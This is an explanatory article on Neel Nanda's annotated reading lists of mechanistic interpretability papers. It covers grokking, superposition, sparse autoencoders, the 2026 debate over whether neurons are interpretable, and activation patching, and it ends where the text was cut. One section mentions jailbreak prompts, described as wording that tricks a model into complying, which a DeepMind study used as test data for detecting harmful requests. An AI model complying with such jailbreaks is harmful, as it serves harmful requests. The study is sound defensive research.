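# Neel Nanda's Annotated Reading List of Mechanistic Interpretability Papers

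## What the list is and how it ranks papers

In October 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. It is a reading guide for people entering the field. Each entry names a paper, gives Nanda's view of what it shows, and often marks which parts to study closely and which to skim or skip. In 2024 he replaced it with a rewritten list under the same title, marked v2.

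Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network works by examining its internals. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does a task well, but nobody writes down the procedure the network learns. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda compared recovering that procedure to working back from a compiled program to its source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

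Nanda no longer expects to understand models fully. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he hoped for a partial understanding, used alongside other safety techniques. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026. Both versions of the list predate these changes, and most of the papers on them belong to the more ambitious programme.

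### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language-model papers on the list study transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a row of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that several of the listed papers analyze, each vector has 768 numbers. The token's vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a vector that every later layer reads from and adds to.

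The layers come in pairs. The first layer in each pair holds attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a transformed version of what it reads from those tokens to the residual stream at the current position. The second, an MLP layer, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds its own fixed vector back in proportion to the output. GPT-2 Small has 12 of these pairs, with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons in each.

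After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations, all the numbers the model computes between the input tokens and the logits, change with every input.

Nanda put *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) in the opening section of both lists. The paper builds its account of the transformer on the idea that, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can study the contributions of individual heads and neurons separately.

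### From priorities to topics

Nanda divided the 2022 list into four priority levels and ordered the papers within each level arbitrarily. Priority 1, "What is Mechanistic Interpretability?", has three entries. The first is "Zoom In", an essay by Chris Olah and colleagues about image-recognition networks. "Zoom In" mainly argues that networks contain understandable features, which connect into understandable circuits. Nanda asked newcomers to read all of it, but more for its outlook than its evidence. He suggested they consider what the world would look like if the claims were false.

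Much of the rest of the list covers image models. Priority 2 includes work on curve detectors, neurons in the image network Inception that respond to curved lines. The researchers wrote weights for artificial neurons by hand, swapped them in for the learned ones, and compared the network's performance. Nanda called the study a gold standard but warned that many of its techniques would not carry over to other models. Priority 3 has a subsection on image circuits, and Priority 4 adds visualisation tools, a study of a game-playing agent, and "everything else Chris Olah has ever written".

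Nanda arranged the 2024 list by topic: foundational work, superposition (how a model represents more features than it has dimensions), sparse autoencoders (a tool for separating those features), activation patching (swapping activations between prompts to find causes), narrow circuits, "paper back-and-forths", and a bonus section. In the back-and-forths, follow-up work found a flaw in a celebrated paper or changed how it is interpreted. Only one paper from the image work remains, a study of neurons in CLIP (a model that handles both images and text), and it is in the bonus section. The list does not include "Zoom In" or the work on curve detectors.

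The 2024 list has 41 entries, and only ten of them had a full entry in 2022. Six of those ten are now in the bonus section, which Nanda describes as not essential. Between the two versions, he added a note to the 2022 list naming 15 newer items he wanted to cover, each with a provisional priority. The 2024 list includes all nine that he had placed in the top three priority levels, but only one of the six at Priority 4. His judgement of individual new papers was therefore fairly steady, but the field around them changed, above all with the arrival of sparse autoencoders, which have a section of eight entries in the 2024 list and had no section in 2022.

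Dropping the image work was a bet on where the useful lessons would come from. Nick Cammarata, who did some of that early work, has since returned to it. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and others misread the evidence from Inception. He reports that ordinary improvements in architecture, with no change in model size or training data, make 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Nanda disputes the essay's wider conclusions, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). A newcomer who reads only the 2024 list will not have seen the older studies that the argument is about.

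### The selection rules

Nanda explains at the top of the 2024 list that he wrote it for people with limited time who want to catch up with the field as fast as possible, not as a literature review. He describes himself as "massively biased towards recent work". He also does not follow the academic custom of crediting whoever published an idea first, so the list is not reliable evidence of who published first.

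Nanda suggests reading all his summaries first, noting which papers appeal, and only then reading a few in depth. He thinks a summary may be about as good as skimming the paper. For sparse autoencoders and activation patching, two of the main techniques, he recommends coding tutorials before any papers. For the logit lens, an early method for reading a model's provisional prediction from its middle layers, he asks readers to absorb one insight, glance at some figures and "skip everything else".

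Nanda put the most important papers in bold. Text copies of the post have lost the bold type, so readers of those copies can judge rank only by his wording. Judging by that wording, three Anthropic papers rank highest. He calls *A Mathematical Framework* an "absolute classic" and *Toy Models of Superposition* "absolutely foundational", and *Towards Monosemanticity*, on sparse autoencoders, is the one he recommends reading in full. Other papers rank far lower, and he thinks his own summaries of them give the key information.

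Nanda sometimes praises an idea without recommending the paper. He calls the study of the indirect object circuit a classic and says he learned a great deal from replicating it, but he doubts that reading it closely is worth the effort. He thinks the ROME paper, on editing facts inside a model, is worth studying closely only as an exercise in spotting its flaw. He therefore ranks papers by how much a newcomer will gain from an hour with them, which can differ a good deal from their importance in the history of the field.

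Nanda later defended the post's opinionated style, arguing that many papers are not worth reading, so a survey that covers everything often helps little. The list also met a practical need. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* noted in 2024 that the most accessible introductions to the field were scattered across blog posts and lists, and cited several of Nanda's own.

### One entry in detail: the paper on grokking

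Grokking is sudden, late generalisation in training. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on unseen ones, then, after much more training, quickly starts to get the unseen ones right. Nanda and his co-authors studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. This addition works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The trained model does the sum with waves. Its embedding turns each input number a into the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a handful of frequencies w, each of them a whole-number multiple of 2π/113. At any one of these frequencies the number becomes an angle on a circle, and adding 113 brings the angle back to where it was, which is exactly the behaviour the task needs. The attention and MLP layers then combine the waves for the two inputs a and b, in effect using two identities from school trigonometry:

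cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

At the output, the model scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency can separate that answer poorly from its neighbours. At w = 2π/113, a candidate that is off by one still scores about 0.998, while at 41 times that frequency it scores about −0.65. The model adds up the scores from all its frequencies, and only the correct answer scores 1 at every one.

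Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track its development during training. The wave circuit grew gradually while memorised answers still dominated the output, well before the model improved on unseen sums. Training also penalised large weights, which eventually removed the memorised answers. The apparent leap in ability came with this removal, after gradual progress that the accuracy figures had not shown.

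Nanda tells readers to study the key claims and the overview of the algorithm. He wants the algorithm to startle them, and then wants them to see that a system built on linear algebra might naturally learn it. He calls this shift "a core mindset for interpreting networks". Readers can skim the detailed evidence, how the circuit develops, and the discussion of phase changes (abrupt shifts during training). He prefers that they do this in the interactive notebook, whose graphics he thinks are much better than static images.

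In 2022 Nanda listed his grokking work as a blog post at Priority 3, under algorithmic tasks, with a "conflict of interest note" saying that he was the main person on the project. He was openly fond of the work, but wrote that grokking was probably not very relevant to real models and that the techniques did not really generalise. By 2024 he had moved the entry to the bonus section under the title of the later paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. He had dropped the note, so only the byline showed his involvement. The reading advice was almost unchanged, but Nanda added that nothing important in the field had properly built on the paper.

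Readers questioned two of his phrases. One reader cited *The Clock and the Pizza* as important work that does build on the paper. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that some networks trained on modular addition learn a different procedure. Nanda thought it was nice but didn't meet his standard for "important". He said fewer than half the papers on his own list would probably meet that standard, so his verdict on the paper's legacy is milder than it sounds.

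The other phrase was his description of the grokking work as "the most (only?) truly rigorous" reverse-engineering in existence. Jason Gross, who researches mathematically provable explanations of small models, replied that *The Clock and the Pizza* seemed comparably rigorous. He also pointed to his own *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, and to a student's finding that some of the "pizza" networks use a neuron's non-linear function to integrate numerically. Gross considered this finding the first non-trivial explanation of a non-linearity in a trained model, meaning one that is far shorter than a table of inputs and outputs and still gives a provable bound. Nanda accepted the criticism and changed the text to "one of the most". He had not read the suggested works closely enough to recommend them, so he added a link to Gross's comment in the entry.

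### How much of the list is Nanda's own work

Nanda says in his introduction that he "shamelessly" recommends his own work, which invites suspicion. The table counts every paper or post that has its own titled entry in the 2024 list, but not follow-ups mentioned only inside another entry. An entry counts as his if the text marks it as work by him, his DeepMind team, or his students at MATS, a research mentoring programme in AI safety.

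| Section of the 2024 list | Entries | Marked as his, his team's or his students' |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational work | 1 | 0 |
| Superposition | 3 | 2 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 | 4 |
| Activation patching | 6 | 3 |
| Narrow circuits | 3 | 0 |
| Paper back-and-forths | 5 | 1 |
| Bonus | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

Nine of the 16 are MATS projects. Another, a paper on an activation function called SoLU, counts only because Nanda writes "we" when describing it; without it the total is 15. Nanda is also the second author of *A Mathematical Framework* and contributed to the paper on induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern), but he doesn't mention his part in either entry. With those two, at least 18 of the 41 come from him or his circle. He warns that he has probably not always marked his involvement, and apologises for it.

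Nanda's own work makes up a large share of the list, but he does not seem to rank it generously. Entries marked as his account for 10 of the 26 in the main sections and 6 of the 15 in the bonus section, nearly the same proportion. He reports that his project on how models store facts failed at its main goal. He also says that SoLU is not worth reading in detail, and that his posts about a model that plays the board game Othello are "not obviously worth reading" for someone who has read his summary.

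The bias more likely comes from what Nanda knows well. He supervised the MATS projects and can say precisely what each one found. Rival work may be missing simply because he had not studied it, as happened with the papers that Gross proposed. Newcomers can't tell from a disclosure in a byline which papers he left out, so they need someone else's list to find them.

### The dispute over academic interpretability

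University researchers were studying the insides of neural networks before the term "mechanistic interpretability" became common, but the 2022 list gives little space to most of that research. Nanda placed two surveys of it at Priority 4. He described one, *Toward Transparent AI*, as a decent guide to "the rest of interpretability", but added that he was "pretty meh" about most of the academic field because he rarely found its insights useful in his own work. He still advised skimming the survey, partly as a check on whether he was being arrogant. He was also unenthusiastic about the other, a survey of research into the language model BERT, though he admitted that he did not know the area well.

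*Toward Transparent AI* surveys inner interpretability, meaning the features a network learns and its internal structure. One reader thought this sounded like mechanistic interpretability itself and asked why Nanda had filed the survey under "the rest". Nanda called this a fair point, saying he had only vaguely skimmed the survey and could imagine changing his mind considerably after reading it properly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* later drew the boundary much as the reader had, treating mechanistic interpretability as one approach within inner interpretability, distinguished chiefly by its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and its motivation in AI safety.

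Another reader asked why people in AI safety dismiss a large academic field that appears to share their goal. Nanda answered that he found this confusing too. He suspected that career incentives were part of the explanation, because mechanistic work was hard to publish and a conscientious supervisor might therefore steer a student away from it. But he said another coherent explanation was that the academic work was excellent and he was "just being a chauvinist", and that he knew alignment researchers who would argue for that view.

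These answers concede most of the criticism. By his own account, Nanda based his low opinion of the academic field on limited reading, so a newcomer has no reason to adopt it. The 2024 list drops both surveys and the remarks about academia. It features university research prominently, including two entries from David Bau's group at Northeastern University and two by Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard, though all of this research is close in method to Nanda's own. The social divide has since narrowed. Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which sets out an agenda for the field, with Bau and researchers from Harvard, MIT and King's College London. Its co-authors also include Stephen Casper of MIT, who had helped write the survey that Nanda skimmed.

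## What the list says about how models represent information

### Where a head attends and what it copies

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* deals with transformers small enough to take apart. Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers, kept at most two layers of attention heads, and rewrote the equations so that each head splits into two operations. The QK circuit (short for query and key) sets where the head attends. The OV circuit (output and value) sets what it copies from there. If x_i is the residual stream at the current position and x_j the residual stream at an earlier one, then:

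score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_OV x_j

The head computes the attention weight A(i, j) with a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Once these weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input, so a researcher can multiply out the matrices and see which next tokens each earlier token makes more likely.

A model with no attention layers can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A head in a one-layer model adds skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together make a particular next token more likely. An earlier "keep" and a current "in" might make "mind" more likely, while "keep" and "at" do the same for "bay". If one head learns both phrases, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its QK circuit depends only on the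 earlier and current tokens, and its OV circuit only on the earlier and next tokens, so the head can't link "in" specifically to "mind". Nanda wants readers to understand why attention produces such bugs so easily.

With two layers, heads can build on each other's output, and the small models used this mainly to form induction heads. Suppose the text so far is "red fox grey owl red". A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and records what it finds:

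| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing useful |
| 2 | fox | "the previous token was red" |
| 3 | grey | "the previous token was fox" |
| 4 | owl | "the previous token was grey" |
| 5 | red | "the previous token was owl" |

At position 5, the induction head in the second layer gives its highest score to positions whose previous token was "red". Position 2 matches, so the head attends to "fox" and copies it, making "fox" the likely next token. A one-layer model can't do this, because when its heads compute their scores, position 2 contains no record of the word before "fox". The paper calls this K-composition, since the first head changes the key that the second matches against. In a test with random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

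Nanda tells readers to study all of this closely but skim the material on eigenvalues and tensor products, which he thinks has the "worst effort per unit insight". He also recommends learning to code a basic transformer first.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the recommendation needed a warning. He argued that one-layer transformers are not equivalent to skip-trigrams, and that many people read more into the induction head hypothesis than the evidence supports. One reason for the first objection is that the softmax makes attention weights add up to 1, so the weight on "keep" depends on every other token in the text, and no fixed table of three-token patterns captures that. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this dependence in a side note. Shlegeris also said that the idealised induction algorithm accounts for little of what those heads do. The random-token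 test doesn't settle that point, because it shows what the heads can do on repeated text, not what they mostly do on ordinary prose.

Nanda called the objection fair and added a caveat to the entry. He still recommends the paper, for reasons more modest and sounder than its headline results. It teaches people to reason about the parts of a transformer, and he thinks the induction head is a good example of an algorithm that attention can implement, even if real heads follow it imperfectly.

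Nanda puts Anthropic's follow-up paper on induction heads in the bonus section because its central idea had already appeared in the *Framework* and nothing important has properly built on the later paper. It reports that induction heads form in models of every size it examined and are crucial to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. Nanda thinks the paper goes "way overboard on rigour". It also reports that the heads form at about the same point in training in all models. He considers this result somewhat overblown, because his own preliminary experiments suggested that the timing depends on the learning rate and on how the model encodes position. He recommends reading the key concepts, the first argument, and the fourth, which shows induction heads helping with translation and with learning from a few examples.

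### More features than dimensions

The *Framework* left out MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because its authors had made little progress in understanding them. Many neurons in these layers are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation. If a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, it can represent each feature as a direction that overlaps slightly with the others, although this causes some interference.

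*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. The paper's network compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and is trained to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Three features in two dimensions show how it works. If their directions are 120 degrees apart and b is zero, each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. When only the first feature is active, the network reads out (1, −0.5, −0.5), which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). When the first two are active together, it reads out (0.5, 0.5, −1), which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both active features appear at half strength.

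The arrangement therefore pays only when features are sparse, that is, rarely active. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p, independently of the others. Two active features give a squared error of 0.5. All three cancel out completely and give an error of 3. The average error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative to superposition is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. This gives an error of 1 whenever the third feature is on, so the average error is p, the probability that it is on. Superposition has an average error of about 0.004 when features are on 5% of the time, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. When features are on 90% of the time, the error is 2.3 with superposition and 0.9 without it.

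Given five features and two dimensions, a trained network represented only the two most important features when all of them were dense. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged in a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found that a network without the ReLU never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

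Nanda asks readers to study the strategic picture and the first two sections of "Toy Models of Superposition" closely. He thinks the later material on how features form pentagons and tetrahedrons is very cool but a distraction that may not apply to real models. The paper also says that some of this structure seems too elegant to be true.

The list's evidence from real language models comes from two of Nanda's own projects. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes restricted to a few neurons. It found single neurons that detect French text, but also found that models recognise compound terms such as "social security" through many polysemantic neurons together. *Fact Finding*, the project on stored facts, failed at its main goal but found many more facts than neurons.

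### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap in this way, looking at one neuron at a time will not separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, defined the strength of feature i and the reconstruction as

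f_i = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

x̂ = b_d + Σ_i f_i d_i

Training adjusts the weights W_e, the biases and the directions d_i to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the balance. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The loss doesn't measure whether people can understand the features, so researchers can only hope they will be understandable and check afterwards.

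Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAEs' dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They argue that the typical feature in that dictionary is interpretable, and that several features affect the model's behaviour in specific ways and don't match any single neuron.

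They had first tried to build models with no superposition, and found that neurons could still be polysemantic. In a simple example, four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, are each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, in which the neuron is polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron is thus not in itself evidence of superposition, which matters for the dispute that began in 2026.

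Nanda recommends reading *Towards Monosemanticity* in full but criticises it for studying only a one-layer model. Features in that model map linearly and directly to the logits, so he isn't surprised that they turned out to be linear. However, he thinks later work on larger models supports the results.

Two of those later papers applied SAEs to large commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic used them on Claude 3 Sonnet and found abstract features that respond to both text and images. One feature for unsafe code also responded to pictures of a browser's security warning. Anthropic then released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up so far that it brought every conversation back to the bridge. Nanda enjoyed the case studies, but his favourite result was that the probability of an SAE learning a concept rose along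 a smooth S-shaped curve with the concept's frequency in the training data and the number of working features.

OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to models as large as GPT-4. It replaced the penalty on active features with a simpler rule that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Nanda was most interested in its proposals for measuring SAE quality. He noted that the paper examined few individual features, and that the GPT-4 features did not seem very interpretable to him, though he had not looked into this properly.

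From the start, it was hard to measure how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric and found nothing satisfactory. In the 2024 list, Nanda proposed a practical standard in his entry on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which had used SAE features to reduce gender bias in a classifier. He wrote that if SAEs are as useful as researchers believe, they should beat existing methods "in a fair fight" on at least some real tasks. The gender-bias result turned out to be weak evidence of this, because deleting gendered words also does well on that task.

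Steering is another case where a simpler method may be enough. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can often find one by subtracting one set of activations from another. For example, a vector computed from "I love you" and "I hate you" can make a model's reply furious when added while it reads a harmless sentence. Nanda says people probably don't need an SAE for steering, though many concluded that they did after seeing Golden Gate Claude. In his view, that demonstration was meant to show that SAE features have real effects inside the model, and it did not include a comparison with steering vectors or prompting.

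In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions the assumption that a direction stands for one concept. He trained one steering vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. These results show that a vector that steers well may not correspond to any one concept, which anyone using steering experiments as evidence of what a feature means has to take into account. Because Hewitt built these vectors for the purpose, they don't show that a model's ordinary features behave this way.

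### The fair fight

Nanda's team ran the kind of test he had asked for. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying). Some prompts were disguised harmful requests, while others quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as converting it to capital letters.

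The linear probe was nearly perfect, scoring 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is flawless. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 features, it fit the training set and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 lower with the chat-trained SAEs.

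SAEs did help find flaws in the data. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so SAEs contributed to the linear probe's success. But the researchers suspected that simpler methods would have found the same flaws.

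The team did not think one failure on one task was enough to abandon the method. Harmful intent may be too loosely defined to match a handful of features, and they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should perform best on this task. They gave more weight to the general pattern, since other groups had also had disappointing results in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploration. This undercuts Nanda's 2024 description of SAEs as one of the most promising tools in the field, although he warned then that views of them might change substantially within a year or two.

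### The case for reading neurons directly

The DeepMind result casts doubt on a remedy for superposition, and Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* casts doubt on whether superposition occurs at all, at least in neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines the circuit that "Zoom In" used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature in an image network appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

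Nanda thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons starting with one meaning and expanding to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might well think these triggers were unrelated.

Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, called poles, separately because they can have different functions. About 90% of poles have one main function, roughly 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata warns that his figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as "one thing",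 so it is only a rough indication.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a different Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could undo.

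Replies came within weeks. One of them, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), extended the sparsity test to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire had also left out an expert that is always switched on. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's own rule from about 8% to about 18%. These results suggest that fully explaining a large model would take much more work, but they don't test whether each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next.

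In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the findings rest on and whether they would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. The 2024 list gives good reason to ask, since its bonus section includes *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which describes a neuron that seemed to have one clear meaning on one dataset and a quite different one on another.

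Shone and Dunlap, two Anthropic researchers, found evidence for Cammarata's view by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Part 2* (2026) tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much like the SAEs in the DeepMind test.

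Of the entries on Nanda's list, this work challenges *Towards Monosemanticity* the most, because that paper's case for SAEs begins with the claim that neurons are a poor unit for understanding a model. If most neurons in modern models are readable, training a second network to replace them is harder to justify. The work challenges *Toy Models* less, because the small networks in that paper do use superposition, though it is now unclear how far MLP neurons in real models do the same.

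GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers, and all of them write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so some sharing of dimensions is hard to avoid. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons, where she thinks it would create too much noise. Anthropic researchers still treat both as affected. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the premise that neurons are polysemantic, and add that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the crowded stream. Unrelated features can then appear strongly connected in the weights, which would make a model's circuits hard to read even if each neuron represented only one feature.

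## What the list says about finding causes inside a model

A linear probe can show that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation and see what happens to the output. The usual method is activation patching, which goes by four other names, as Nanda complains in the 2024 list.

### Swapping activations between prompts

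Nanda recommends using a contrast pair to find where a model stores a fact, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball. The pair consists of two prompts that are as alike as possible apart from the behaviour of interest, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". The researcher runs the model on the Jordan prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Ruth prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved value. Both prompts are in English and about sport, so this patch changes only what differs between the two men. Deleting components until the model gets the answer wrong is a poor method, because the deleted part may have done something more general, such as recognising that the sentence is about sport or is in English.

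Researchers often score the result by the logit difference, here the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "baseball". Say it is 4 on the Jordan prompt, −2 on the Ruth prompt, and 1 on the Ruth prompt after patching. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust the logit difference most, because components add to the logits directly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But the logit difference can mislead. A patch that broke the model, giving the two sports equal logits, would move the difference from −2 to 0 and score a third. They therefore also advise looking at each answer's logit separately.

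The direction of the patch matters too. Copying an activation from the Jordan run into the Ruth run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "basketball", while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how the two tests can give different results. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires when both words are present there. If the prompt consists of random words and the researcher restores only the head's output, the neuron doesn't fire because "Peace" is still missing. If the prompt is correct and the researcher corrupts the head's output, the model no longer produces "Prize".

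In the Nobel example, the head carries relevant information but can't restore the answer alone. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, doesn't account for such cases. It says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else.

### A faster approximation

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once. For a patch from prompt A into prompt B, the estimate is

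(act_A − act_B) · grad_B

The gradient, grad_B, measures how quickly the logit difference on prompt B changes with each number in the activation. If an activation is (3, 1) on A and (1, 2) on B, and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimate is (2, −1) · (0.5, −1) = 2, so the patch should raise the logit difference by about 2.

Attribution patching needs two forward runs to get the activations and one backward pass to get all the gradients. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speedup for testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch whole layers first and then split up only the important ones.

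The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Nanda found this assumption reasonable for small pieces, such as one head's output, but bad for the whole residual stream. Attention is a particular problem because when a head already gives one token a weight of 0.999, the softmax is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.001. The formula then predicts almost no effect, even if the real patch would send the weight to zero. Kramár and colleagues corrected this by recalculating the attention weights before applying the approximation.

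They also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancelled their effect through later layers, so a small error in the estimate could cause it to miss them. To correct for this, they repeated the estimate with each layer's gradient blocked in turn. Even without these corrections, attribution patching beat the other shortcuts they tried. They still recommend using it as a filter and checking the top candidates with real patches. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same approximation to the connections between components, and it outperformed all existing automated methods for finding circuits.

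### The indirect object circuit

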